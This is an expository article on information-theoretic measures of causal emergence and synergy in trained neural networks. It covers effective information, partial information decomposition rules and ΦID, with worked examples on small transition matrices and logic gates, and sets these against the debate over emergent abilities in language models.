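# Measuring Causal Emergence and Synergy in Trained Neural Networks

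## The question and the quantities it needs

A neural network is a program made of many small numerical units, and training automatically tunes the strength of every connection between them until the network performs some task. The people who train a large language model can see all of its billions of connection strengths, but nobody can tell from them how the model does its work. Researchers studying causal emergence and synergy in trained networks ask whether the networks are also organised at a coarser level, in groups of units or in quantities that depend on many units at once, and whether a number computed from a network's insides can show this. They use information theory, which researchers had already applied to brains, gene networks and simulated flocks of birds.

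Such a number would have practical uses. If a few coarse variables predict what a network will do next, an engineer can monitor or steer only those. If some information exists only in the joint state of many units, a researcher who inspects neurons one at a time will miss it and may conclude that the network does not hold it. A number could also help people assess the common claim that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that without a formal framework such claims are "impossible to compare or even meaningfully dispute".

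### Emergence as a jump in a test score

The word "emergence" first became popular in language model research with a different meaning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) against the amount of computation spent on training, and looked for curves that stay at the level of guessing and then climb. In one of their examples, three-digit addition and subtraction, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, and they placed the start of the ability at the version with 13 billion parameters. Where the jump occurs is a matter of judgment. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, place it at 175 billion parameters, where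 accuracy on three-digit addition is 80%, compared with 8% at 13 billion and 1% at 6 billion.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring rule produces many of the jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. The expected score is then *p*⁵. As *p* rises in even steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. If the test instead gave equal credit for each correct digit, the expected score would rise in the same even steps as *p*.

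Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer improved at small scales, where the official scores were still flat. They thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer with every digit correct. Later work gives them some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams. Performance began to rise sharply at the same threshold of training loss (the model's average error in predicting text) whether the score was accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the squared error of the predicted probabilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models across random seeds, the arbitrary numbers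 that fix a network's starting point, and found that the results fell into clusters even on a continuous error score. A textbook treatment from this month, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still calls the suddenness contested. The scoring rule probably accounts for a good share of the jumps, but not all of them.

Krakauer and colleagues consider the dispute irrelevant, because a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Fluid dynamics describes water through bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass without tracking molecules, and that description works without any sudden change. A program that fails until its last piece is in place jumps from failure to success, but no one would call that jump emergent. Krakauer and colleagues ask instead for coarse-grained variables inside the network that predict its behaviour and "screen off" the detail, meaning that once these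 variables are known, the individual weights add nothing to the prediction. Outward behaviour cannot show that such variables exist. Their nearest example is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and researchers found a representation of the board inside it. They are cautious even about this example, because another study described the same internal model as a large bag of separate heuristics, and the evidence that the network uses its board to predict moves was weak.

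That standard is demanding, and it lists conditions without giving a formula. Measures of causal emergence and synergy are candidates for the formula. Riedl and Rosas argue that a criterion based on synergy, unlike the benchmark definition, does not depend on how anyone scores performance. This is correct, but as they acknowledge, the criterion does depend on what counts as a part, what the parts are supposed to be informative about, the time span, and the rule for separating shared information from joint information. Researchers could easily disagree about these choices as they have about performance metrics.

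### What there is to measure inside a network

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a connection strength (a weight), adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The output for a given input is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A small image classifier may consist only of such layers. In a recurrent network, activations at one moment also feed back in as inputs at the next.

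Most large language models are transformers, which have more kinds of parts. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. A layer typically has two stages. In the attention stage, several attention heads work in parallel, each bringing a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions to the current position. In the feed-forward stage, ordinary neurons then process each position separately. Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, have many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, in a layer, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them.

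A language model generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the final state of the residual stream. The surrounding software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model's activity is therefore ordered in two ways, from layer to layer within a run and from token to token across runs. Either ordering could serve as the time axis in a measurement.

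### Bits, and the XOR gate

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a variable. For a variable *X* whose values *x* have probabilities *p(x)*, it is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

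$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

where *H(Y|X)* is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result. If she is always truthful, her call carries 1 bit about the coin. If she gets it wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the call carries 0.53. If she calls at random, it carries 0. The quantity is never negative, and it is the same in both directions.

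Both families of measures turn on a fact about mutual information that a very small device makes visible. An XOR gate ("exclusive or") has two inputs and gives 1 when they differ:

| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally likely, the output is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Learning that A is 0 leaves only the top two rows, where the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. So A carries 0 bits about the output, and by the same reasoning so does B. Together they carry the full 1 bit, because the output depends on whether the inputs match (their parity), which can't be determined from either input alone. If the inputs were two neurons and the output were the network's answer, a researcher who tested each neuron separately would wrongly conclude that neither has anything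 to do with the answer.

### Observing a network and intervening on it

Those figures hold only because all four rows were equally likely. Suppose that in real use A is 1 nine times in ten, while B stays a fair coin. Guessing that the output is the opposite of B is then right 90% of the time, and B alone carries 0.53 bits about the output. A alone still carries 0. If the two inputs always agree in real use, the output never changes, so there is no information about it to find. The gate is the same in every case, so a figure computed by observing a network as it runs on data describes both the mechanism and the data.

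A second limit of observation is that correlation does not establish influence. Two neurons that take their input from the same earlier neuron will rise and fall together, and their mutual information may be high even though switching one off would not affect the other. To learn about influence, a researcher has to intervene by setting an activation and seeing what follows. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) places this distinction in computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, in which association and intervention are separate levels of causal knowledge and data from one level do not in general answer questions about the other.

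Neural networks are unusually easy to intervene on. A few lines of code can set ten thousand units to chosen values and rerun the network on the same input, which a neuroscientist cannot do with a brain. One common intervention is ablation, which silences a unit to see what the network can no longer do. Another is the maximum-entropy intervention, which sets the inputs of a mechanism to every possible state equally often. This removes the dependence on data that spoiled the XOR figures, but in a trained network, most of the states it visits may be patterns of activity that no real input ever produces.

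### One phrase for two ideas

Effective information (EI) is mutual information under a maximum-entropy intervention. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi built a theory of emergence on it in 2013. To compute EI, a researcher takes the rule that turns a system's present state into its next one, starts the system from every state equally often, and calculates how many bits the present state carries about the next. The researcher then merges states or units into coarser ones and repeats the calculation. EI can rise even though merging discards detail, because the system now starts from each coarse state equally often, and these states may lead to more clearly distinct outcomes than the fine ones did. In the theory, such a rise is called causal emergence and means that the coarse description has more causal power than the fine one.

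In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition (PID), which splits the information that several sources provide about a target into a redundant part that each source carries, parts unique to one source, and a synergistic part available only from the sources together, as in an XOR gate. ΦID extends PID from a single target to a system's joint future. Fernando Rosas and colleagues defined causal emergence in 2020 as the case where some macro-variable, a quantity computed from many units, predicts the future in a way that no single unit does. A simpler quantity, Ψ, serves as a quick test for it. Researchers usually compute these quantities from observed activity. Yuan and colleagues criticize the approach for this, because it calls emergence "causal" on the basis of correlations.

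The two senses can disagree about the same system. Suppose that at every step, on-off unit A takes the value of a fresh coin toss, and on-off unit B takes whichever value preserves the pair's parity, meaning whether the two units match or differ. All four starting states are equally likely. Neither unit's present value alone carries any information about the next parity, but the present parity determines it completely, giving 1 bit. This is a clear case of causal emergence by the decomposition standard. By the EI standard there is no emergence, because the fine description with four states and the coarse description with two states (the parity) both have 1 bit of EI. That result changes if EI is divided by the largest value it could take, which Yuan and colleagues note is often done when comparing descriptions of different sizes. The coarse description then scores higher, with 1 bit out of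 a possible 1, against 1 out of a possible 2 for the fine description.

### The choices, in order

A reader of the claim "this network shows causal emergence" therefore needs to know how someone arrived at it. The theory does not determine the choices below. It helps to make them in this order, because the early ones limit the later ones.

1. Measure. EI and the decomposition measures answer different questions. Within PID there is a further decision, since for two sources the theory gives three equations for four unknown quantities, and the researcher has to add a rule for redundancy.
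2. Units. A part may be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a whole layer. A head's output is a long list of numbers, so somebody also has to decide how to summarise it.
3. Time. "The next step" may be the next layer, the next token or the next tick of a recurrent network, and the prediction may reach one step ahead or several.
4. Inputs. The researcher either runs the network on natural data or randomises its activations. The XOR gate with a lopsided input shows how much can hang on this.
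5. Estimator. Nobody has the true probabilities, only samples, and chance patterns in samples pass for information. Two unrelated coins, tossed ten times each, will usually appear to share more than 0 bits. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy suffers badly here, because it is what remains after subtracting large estimated quantities from one another.
6. Comparison. A figure of 0.2 bits means little alone. It needs something beside it, such as the same calculation on shuffled data or on a network of the same design before training.

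## Effective information: does a coarser description have more causal power?

Effective information comes from research on consciousness. In 2003 Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns proposed replacing the activity of one part of a system with random noise and measuring how many bits of that noise reached another part. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi applied the idea to a whole system in 2013, treating its present state as the source and its next state as the target.

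The resulting score is easy to compute on paper, but researchers disagree about whether a higher score for a coarser description means more causal power. Most of the dispute is about how to weight the random interventions.

### From a transition matrix to a number

The calculation starts from a transition matrix, a table with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. The entry *T<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that a system now in state *i* will be in state *j* at the next step. With *N* states,

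$$EI = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{T_{ij}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k T_{kj}}$$

The denominator is the probability of reaching state *j* when all *N* starting states are equally likely, so each term compares the probability of reaching *j* from *i* with the average over all starting states. Yuan and colleagues, who write EI in an equivalent form, consider its main advantage to be that it depends only on the matrix.

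Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, works with a system of four states. States 1, 2 and 3 move at random among themselves, and state 4 stays where it is:

| Present state | Next: state 1 | Next: state 2 | Next: state 3 | Next: state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| State 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| State 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

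If a researcher starts the system in each state equally often, each state occurs a quarter of the time at the next step. Starting in state 1 rules out state 4 and raises the chance of states 1, 2 and 3 from 1/4 to 1/3 each, which provides log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits of information about the next state. Starting in state 2 or 3 provides the same amount. Starting in state 4 makes the next state certain, which provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The average, (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.811 bits, is the EI of the fine description.

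A coarser description merges states 1 to 3 into one state, A, and relabels state 4 as B. To set the system to A, the researcher picks one of the three fine states at random. A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so if she sets the system to A and B equally often, the EI is 1 bit. The gain of 0.189 bits over the fine description is the causal emergence. No other grouping of the four states reaches 1 bit.

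### Noise and convergence

The highest possible EI is log₂ *N*. A system falls short of it if some states have several possible successors, or if several states tend to lead to the same place. Two coefficients separate these effects:

$$\text{determinism} = 1 - \frac{H(\text{next}\,|\,\text{present})}{\log_2 N} \qquad \text{degeneracy} = 1 - \frac{H(\text{next})}{\log_2 N}$$

$$EI = \log_2 N \times (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy})$$

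Determinism is 1 when each state always leads to the same next state, and 0 when the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 when all next states occur equally often, and 1 when the system always ends in the same state. Hoel calls determinism minus degeneracy "effectiveness" and the factor log₂ *N* "size". Merging states always reduces size, so EI can rise only if effectiveness rises by a larger factor than size falls.

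In the four-state system, the shortfall comes entirely from noise. It would come entirely from convergence if states 1, 2 and 3 all went to state 1, while state 4 still stayed put. If each starting state is equally likely, the system is then next in state 1 three-quarters of the time and in state 4 one quarter of the time. That distribution has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and since the starting state fully determines the next state, the EI is again 0.811 bits. Merging states 1 to 3 gives the same two-state description as before.

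| Description | Size (bits) | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states, random version | 2 | 0.406 | 0 | 0.811 |
| Four states, converging version | 2 | 1 | 0.594 | 0.811 |
| Two merged states, either version | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The converging version is the better model of a trained network. With deliberate randomness switched off, a layer always gives the same output for the same input, so its determinism is already 1 at the finest scale. A coarser description can therefore raise EI only by reducing degeneracy. Networks have plenty of degeneracy. For example, many neurons turn every negative total into zero. But if a network sent each state to a different next state, its EI would already be at the maximum, and merging any states would lower it.

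Hoel's own noiseless example is a circuit of six AND gates, each of which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The circuit has an EI of 2.43 bits out of a possible 6, and its best coarse description has an EI of 3 bits. Three copies of the converging system side by side would have the same EI values.

### Where the extra 0.189 bits come from

The researcher started the system in state 4 a quarter of the time when calculating for the fine description, but half the time when calculating for the coarse description, where the same state is called B.

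The gain disappears if she uses the same weights for both descriptions. Suppose she applies the coarse weights to the fine description, with 1/6 on each of states 1 to 3 and 1/2 on state 4. In the random version, the next state then has an entropy of 1.792 bits, of which 0.792 remain once the present state is known, so the fine description carries exactly 1 bit. The converging version also carries exactly 1 bit with these weights. If she instead applies the original weights to the coarse description, with 3/4 on A and 1/4 on B, the coarse figure falls to 0.811 bits.

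In every system, merging states cannot increase the mutual information between the present and next states if the weights on the fine states stay the same. This follows from the data processing inequality. Any gain in EI from merging therefore comes from a change in the intervention distribution, the weights the researcher uses to choose starting states.

The weights depend in turn on how many fine states the modeller lists. If the system moves at random among seven states instead of three, the EI of the fine description drops to 0.54 bits, and with 999 it is about 0.01 bits, while the EI of the coarse description stays at 1 bit. Hoel uses this family of systems to show how large causal emergence can become. But a modeller can also increase the emergence by dividing the random group more finely, without changing how the system moves between A and B.

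Hoel recognises that the gain in EI comes from how the interventions are weighted, and his 2016 paper makes this central to his theory. He treats the system as a communication channel in Shannon's sense, with interventions as the messages sent and effects as the messages received. A channel's capacity is the highest mutual information between input and output over all choices of input weights. A sender who uses the four states as four symbols attempts 2 bits per step and makes many errors. If she uses only A and B, she sends 1 bit per step without errors, so a 12-bit message takes twelve steps instead of six but arrives intact. On this reading, a coarse description is an error-correcting code. Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any description of it can reach, and notes that this can approach the channel capacity but never exceed it.

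The mathematics is correct, but it supports the claim of extra causal power less strongly than Hoel wants. Channel capacity is a property of the fine matrix. In the four-state system it is already 1 bit before any states are merged, and the coarse description only reaches that capacity. Merging states is a simple way to find good weights, which is useful but much less surprising than extra causal power would be.

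The channel view gives a quick test to run before any search. If all rows of the matrix contain the same numbers in different orders and all columns have equal sums, equal weights are already the best possible, so no coarse description can have a higher EI.

Hoel has also defended giving equal weight to the states within each scale. He argues that otherwise anyone comparing a light switch with its bulb would have to weight the switch's positions by the atoms in them. That is a good reason for an engineer, who will set the switch either up or down, to treat the two positions equally. But a comparison between scales then compares the results of two different experiments, and the results differ partly because the experiments do.

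### What it means to set a coarse state

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to how Hoel's theory defines a coarse intervention. In that theory, setting the system to a coarse state A means averaging over the fine states inside A, even when they have different effects. Total cholesterol is a standard example of the problem. If two kinds of cholesterol affect the heart differently, raising total cholesterol has no definite effect until someone specifies the mixture.

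Suppose that state 3 of the four-state system now moves to any of the four states with equal probability, while states 1 and 2 behave as in the random version. The EI of the fine description is 0.693 bits. Merging states 1 to 3 into A raises it to 0.788 bits, which still qualifies as causal emergence under the theory. Yet the coarse model gives A a one-in-twelve chance of moving to B. This is wrong for every state in A, since the chance is zero from states 1 and 2 and one in four from state 3. With the coarse weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the fine description carries 0.860 bits, so merging loses information here.

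Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, trace this kind of failure to how the original theory selects a grouping, which is by maximising EI without including closure in the objective. A coarse description is closed if running the fine system and then merging its states gives the same result as merging first and then running the coarse model. Later researchers also require the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy. Liu and Zhang argue more generally that whether a system counts as emergent always depends on the chosen property and coarse-graining. Searching for the grouping with the best score makes the choice of coarse-graining less arbitrary, but researchers still have to choose which property to score.

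Eberhardt and Lee also object that leaving a variable out and then coarse-graining can give a different result from coarse-graining first and then leaving the variable out, although a modeller would expect the order not to matter. This is awkward for anyone studying a large network, where researchers nearly always leave most of the variables out.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) doubts that a gain in EI is causal in the sense that matters in debates about emergence. He points out that setting a coarse state also sets some fine state, because the coarse state consists of nothing else. A fine-level causal process therefore accompanies every coarse one, and only the description has changed. He concludes that EI tracks how good a causal explanation is, and that the emergence is real but weak, in that the coarse description picks out a stable pattern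 that makes prediction and control easier. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls finding almost nothing in an essay by Hoel that a strict reductionist would dispute. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory.

Dewhurst's modest reading is probably enough for someone measuring a neural network. An engineer deciding which variables to monitor needs a good causal explanation, and it matters little whether the coarser description also has a new metaphysical power.

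### Whether other measures agree

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, tested whether the gain is specific to EI by using about a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields. They built a system with two groups of eight states that always jumps from one group to the other, and varied how random or convergent the individual jumps were. They also tried three intervention distributions: equal weights on all states, weights matching how often the system visits each state on its own, and equal weights on states close to the current one.

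Every measure gave a higher value to the coarse description under some conditions. The only combination without causal emergence was overall EI under the observed frequencies. Comolatti and Hoel treat this as a sign that EI is the most conservative of the measures, and they credit Aaronson with raising the case as a criticism. The data processing inequality predicts this result, because under the observed frequencies the weight on each coarse state is the sum of the weights on its fine states.

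The agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen separate confirmations, because Comolatti and Hoel show that most of the measures combine the same two ingredients. These are sufficiency, the probability of an effect given its cause, and necessity, which is high when the effect rarely happens without that cause. Their coarse description is also perfectly deterministic and free of degeneracy by construction, however noisy the fine one becomes. Sufficiency tends to rise when states are merged because the coarse description predicts only the group, while the fine one predicts the exact state. In the random four-state system, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/3, while A leads to A with probability 1. This increase does not come from the choice of weights.

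### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025) revises his theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepting that the original version depended too heavily on EI and its equal weights. He adds that the original version found only one best scale, whereas a computer, for example, has causal structure in its circuits, machine code and operating system.

The new theory scores a description by determinism plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is 1 minus degeneracy. (Hoel also gives a version with plain sufficiency and necessity.) This is the old effectiveness, or EI divided by log₂ *N*. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

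1. List the possible groupings and discard any whose behaviour is inconsistent with the fine system.
2. Find the grouping with the highest score. If several tie, take the one that merges least.
3. Take the longest chain of valid groupings that leads from the fine description to that endpoint.
4. Record how much the score rises at each step. The total is the causal emergence, and each rise is that scale's own contribution.

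In the random four-state system, the score starts at 0.406. Merging states 1 and 2 raises it to 0.579, and adding state 3 to the merged group raises it to 1. The total emergence is 0.594, with 29% from the intermediate scale and 71% from the last. Hoel calls the entropy of these shares emergent complexity, which here is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. In his comparison of two eight-state systems, emergent complexity is 2.07 bits for the one with an added intermediate structure and 1.67 bits for the one without it.

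This repairs some of the faults. The consistency check targets cases like the leaky state 3, where a coarse state mixes fine states that lead to different outcomes. The path also counts intermediate scales that a search for a single maximum would ignore. And the new score detects emergence in some systems where the old one found none. Take eight states in two blocks of four, with every state jumping at random inside its own block. EI is 1 bit both before and after merging each block into one state, so the original theory finds no emergence despite the clear two-level structure, whereas the new score rises from 1/3 to 1.

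Hoel also says that the new theory no longer needs equal weights to detect emergence, and the four-state system supports this. With weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the fine description scores 0.5 and the coarse one 1. But both descriptions carry exactly 1 bit, and the coarse one scores higher only because 1 bit is all that two states could carry and half of what four could. The new score measures how fully a description uses its own states, which is easier with fewer states. In 2016 Hoel himself argued for keeping size in the measure. A dial with 256 settings that controls 256 levels of brightness has an EI of 8 bits and an ordinary light switch has 1, and he wanted the measure to reflect that difference, but the two have the same effectiveness.

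The theory is limited in practice because it follows one path, while most systems have many that do not fit into a single chain. The number of groupings also grows very rapidly as states are added. Hoel suggests stopping when the gains become negligible, or estimating the gains from the matrix's singular values, which summarise how strongly the matrix preserves differences between starting states.

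### When to choose EI

EI is about the effects of setting a mechanism's states rather than what those states predict. As Hoel notes in *a primer on causal emergence*, swimwear sales in June may predict air-conditioner sales in July, even if changing the first would not affect the second.

EI suits a mechanism whose states a researcher can list and set, such as a logic circuit, a small recurrent network of on-off units, or a single narrow layer with its activations sorted into a few levels. Ten on-off units already have 1,024 states and a transition matrix of about a million entries, and each further unit quadruples the matrix. EI also suits questions about the wiring itself, regardless of what data the network receives. Weighting all states equally is a poor choice for studying what a network does with real inputs, because many of those states may be off-manifold activations. EI is also unsuited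 to testing whether several units carry information only jointly.

A reported gain in EI should come with the determinism, degeneracy and size of both descriptions, along with the information that the fine description carries under the coarse description's weights. This last quantity can never be lower than the coarse EI, and the difference between them is the information lost by merging states. In the original four-state system the difference is zero, so the two-state description carries as much information as the four-state one under those weights. In the version with the leaky state 3, merging loses 0.072 bits, even though EI rises in both systems.

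## Synergy: information that only the parts together carry

A gate that copies input A and ignores input B has an EI of 1 bit, and so does an XOR gate. EI is a single total for the whole mechanism, so it does not show whether the inputs contribute separately or only in combination. Partial information decomposition (PID) separates the two cases. In a network, its sources might be two neurons, and its target might be the network's answer or the state of the same neurons one step later.

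### Three equations for four unknowns

For two sources, Williams and Beer's decomposition has four terms: redundancy (Red), information unique to each source (Un₁ and Un₂) and synergy (Syn). Mutual information supplies three equations:

$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

One of the four quantities stays free, but the equations do fix the difference between two of them:

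$$\text{Red} - \text{Syn} = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

A rule that finds more redundancy in the same data must therefore find exactly as much extra synergy.

For an XOR gate, the three equations are enough to determine the synergy. Neither input alone carries any information about the output, so redundancy and unique information are both zero and synergy is 1 bit. An AND gate with fair inputs outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so its output has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If A is 0, the output is 0, and if A is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing A therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so A carries 0.311 bits about the output, and so does B. Together they carry all 0.811 bits. Synergy must exceed redundancy by 0.189 bits, but redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, because the three equations don't determine how much of the information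 A carries is the same as the information B carries.

### Four rules and two small examples

Minimum mutual information (MMI) sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources individually carry about the target. For the AND gate, this gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. The less informative source never has any unique information, because everything it carries about the target counts as shared.

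BROJA, named after the initials of its five authors, finds the least information the two sources could jointly carry about the target if each source's own relationship to the target stayed the same. Synergy is the amount by which the real joint information exceeds that minimum. In the AND gate, the two inputs could always agree without changing how either one relates to the output. The second input would then add nothing, and the joint information would fall to 0.311 bits. The synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits, as under MMI.

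Synergistic disclosure defines synergy directly, as the most information about the target that any signal can carry if it is computable from both sources together but statistically independent of each source separately. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses it as one way to measure emergence. For two fair bits, the best signal is their parity. If the inputs of an AND gate differ, the output is 0, and if they match, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The synergy is therefore the 0.311 bits that the parity carries about the output.

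Another rule keeps redundancy and synergy as small as the equations allow, so at most one of them is above zero. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that Hi-Fi, a method for ranking the importance of input features, reduces to this rule when there are two sources.

The rules also give different results for a target that copies two independent fair bits. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, and together they carry 2.

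| Rule | AND gate: redundancy | AND gate: synergy | Two-bit copy: redundancy | Two-bit copy: synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.311 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic disclosure | 0.123 | 0.311 | 1 | 1 |
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |

(For synergistic disclosure, the redundancy figures come from putting its synergy into the equation for Red − Syn.)

MMI gives the copy a full bit of redundancy, although the two sources share no information. This is because it compares only how much information each source carries about the target, and here each carries one bit. Critics made the same complaint about Williams and Beer's own rule soon after its publication.

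The result has some justification, though. The target has four values, A, B, C and D, for the source pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Learning that the first source is 0 rules out C and D, and learning that the second is 0 rules out B and D. Both observations rule out D, and someone who knows the target only as a variable with four values could reasonably call that shared information. The intuition that nothing is shared depends on knowing that the target consists of two separate parts, which a researcher does know when the target is the next state of two neurons.

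### What a synergy figure can support

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) checked 19 proposed rules against about twenty properties that researchers have wanted in such a rule. BROJA has the most (16) but works only for two sources. The paper finds no consensus on a best rule, and some of the properties contradict each other. For instance, with three or more sources, no rule that meets the basic requirements can keep every term non-negative, give the same result however outcomes are labelled, and also give zero redundancy when the target copies independent sources. MMI lacks the last of these properties.

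They advise first deciding how independent sources should behave. For systems that evolve in time, they suggest that one could expect independent parts to provide only unique information about their joint future, with no redundancy or synergy. MMI does not meet this expectation, although researchers commonly use it for such systems.

Van Santen and colleagues place the competing decompositions on a scale by their overlap, defined as the smaller of redundancy and synergy. Hi-Fi has zero overlap, MMI has the largest overlap possible, and every other decomposition without negative terms falls between them. Riedl and Rosas note that MMI can serve as an upper bound on redundancy. Because Red − Syn is fixed, MMI also gives an upper bound on synergy.

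Van Santen and colleagues simulated on-off targets whose log-odds were a sum of contributions from two inputs, with no interaction between them. MMI gave positive synergy in 86% of these systems. In 46% of them, it did so even though synergy did not exceed redundancy, and 68% of the total synergy it measured was overlap. This synergy is not necessarily all false, because whether two inputs "interact" depends on the scale used to measure their effects. The AND gate, for example, is a limiting case of such an additive model, yet it has positive synergy under all four rules above.

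The safest claim is therefore that synergy exceeds redundancy, or the reverse, because this comparison does not depend on the rule. For the same reason, agreement among several rules is not extra evidence for it. The amount of synergy, such as 0.5 bits between two neurons, does depend on the rule, so a reader should ask for the range across rules. For the AND gate, that range is 0.189 to 0.5 bits. Van Santen and colleagues recommend the low end as the cautious choice for claims of synergy and the high end for claims of unique information. No decomposition of observed data can supply the assumptions needed to claim that two units physically act together.

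### Following information through time

The information that two units' present states carry about their joint next state is the time-delayed mutual information:

$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1})$$

A researcher can apply PID to this directly, with the present units as sources and their joint future as the target. But as *Greater than the parts* (2021) points out, PID then treats the future as a single block and can't distinguish effects on its different parts. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which *Beyond integrated information* (2019) introduced, splits each of the four PID terms into four according to how the future units hold the information. That gives sixteen terms, and each has a name of the form "how the information is held now → how it is held next". Some simple systems of on-off units consist of a single term:

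| Term | What the two units do | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Red→Red | Both always hold the same bit and keep it | Shared information stays shared |
| Un₁→Un₂ | Unit 2 takes unit 1's old value, unit 1 takes a fresh coin toss | Transfer |
| Un₁→Red | Both take unit 1's old value | Copying |
| Syn→Un₁ | Unit 1 takes the XOR of both old values, unit 2 takes a fresh coin toss | Downward causation |
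| Syn→Syn | Each unit looks random, but the parity of the pair persists | Causal decoupling |

The terms "downward causation" and "causal decoupling" come from Rosas and colleagues. They use "downward causation" to mean that the units jointly predict something about a single unit that no unit predicts alone, and "causal decoupling" to mean that a joint property of the units predicts a later joint property.

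*DIPHINE* (2026) also notes that older measures are sums of ΦID terms, so ΦID can separate effects that those measures combine. For example, transfer entropy from unit 1 to unit 2 is the information that unit 1's present adds about unit 2's future once unit 2's present is known. It is the sum of Un₁→Un₂, Un₁→Red, Syn→Un₂ and Syn→Red, so it includes both simple transfer and XOR-like effects.

To find sixteen unknowns, a researcher needs sixteen quantities:

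1. Nine are ordinary mutual informations, from unit 1, unit 2 or both in the present to unit 1, unit 2 or both in the future.
2. Six are PID redundancies. Three are what the present units redundantly carry about future unit 1, future unit 2 and the joint future. The other three run backwards, from the future units to the present ones.
3. The last is the double redundancy, meaning information that both present units carry and that appears in both future units.

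*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) requires the double-redundancy function to agree with an ordinary PID rule wherever both apply. MMI extends naturally, and *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) sets the double redundancy, Red→Red, to the smallest of the four mutual informations between one present unit and one future unit. Möbius inversion then works upwards from Red→Red, subtracting from each larger quantity the terms already found inside it. The last term, Syn→Syn, adds eight of the sixteen quantities and subtracts the other eight, so an error in any of them affects it.

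The pair with persistent parity is the simplest example of the calculation. Neither present unit alone predicts anything, and even the complete present state does not predict either future unit alone, so fifteen of the sixteen quantities are zero. The remaining one, from the joint present to the joint future, is 1 bit, all of it Syn→Syn.

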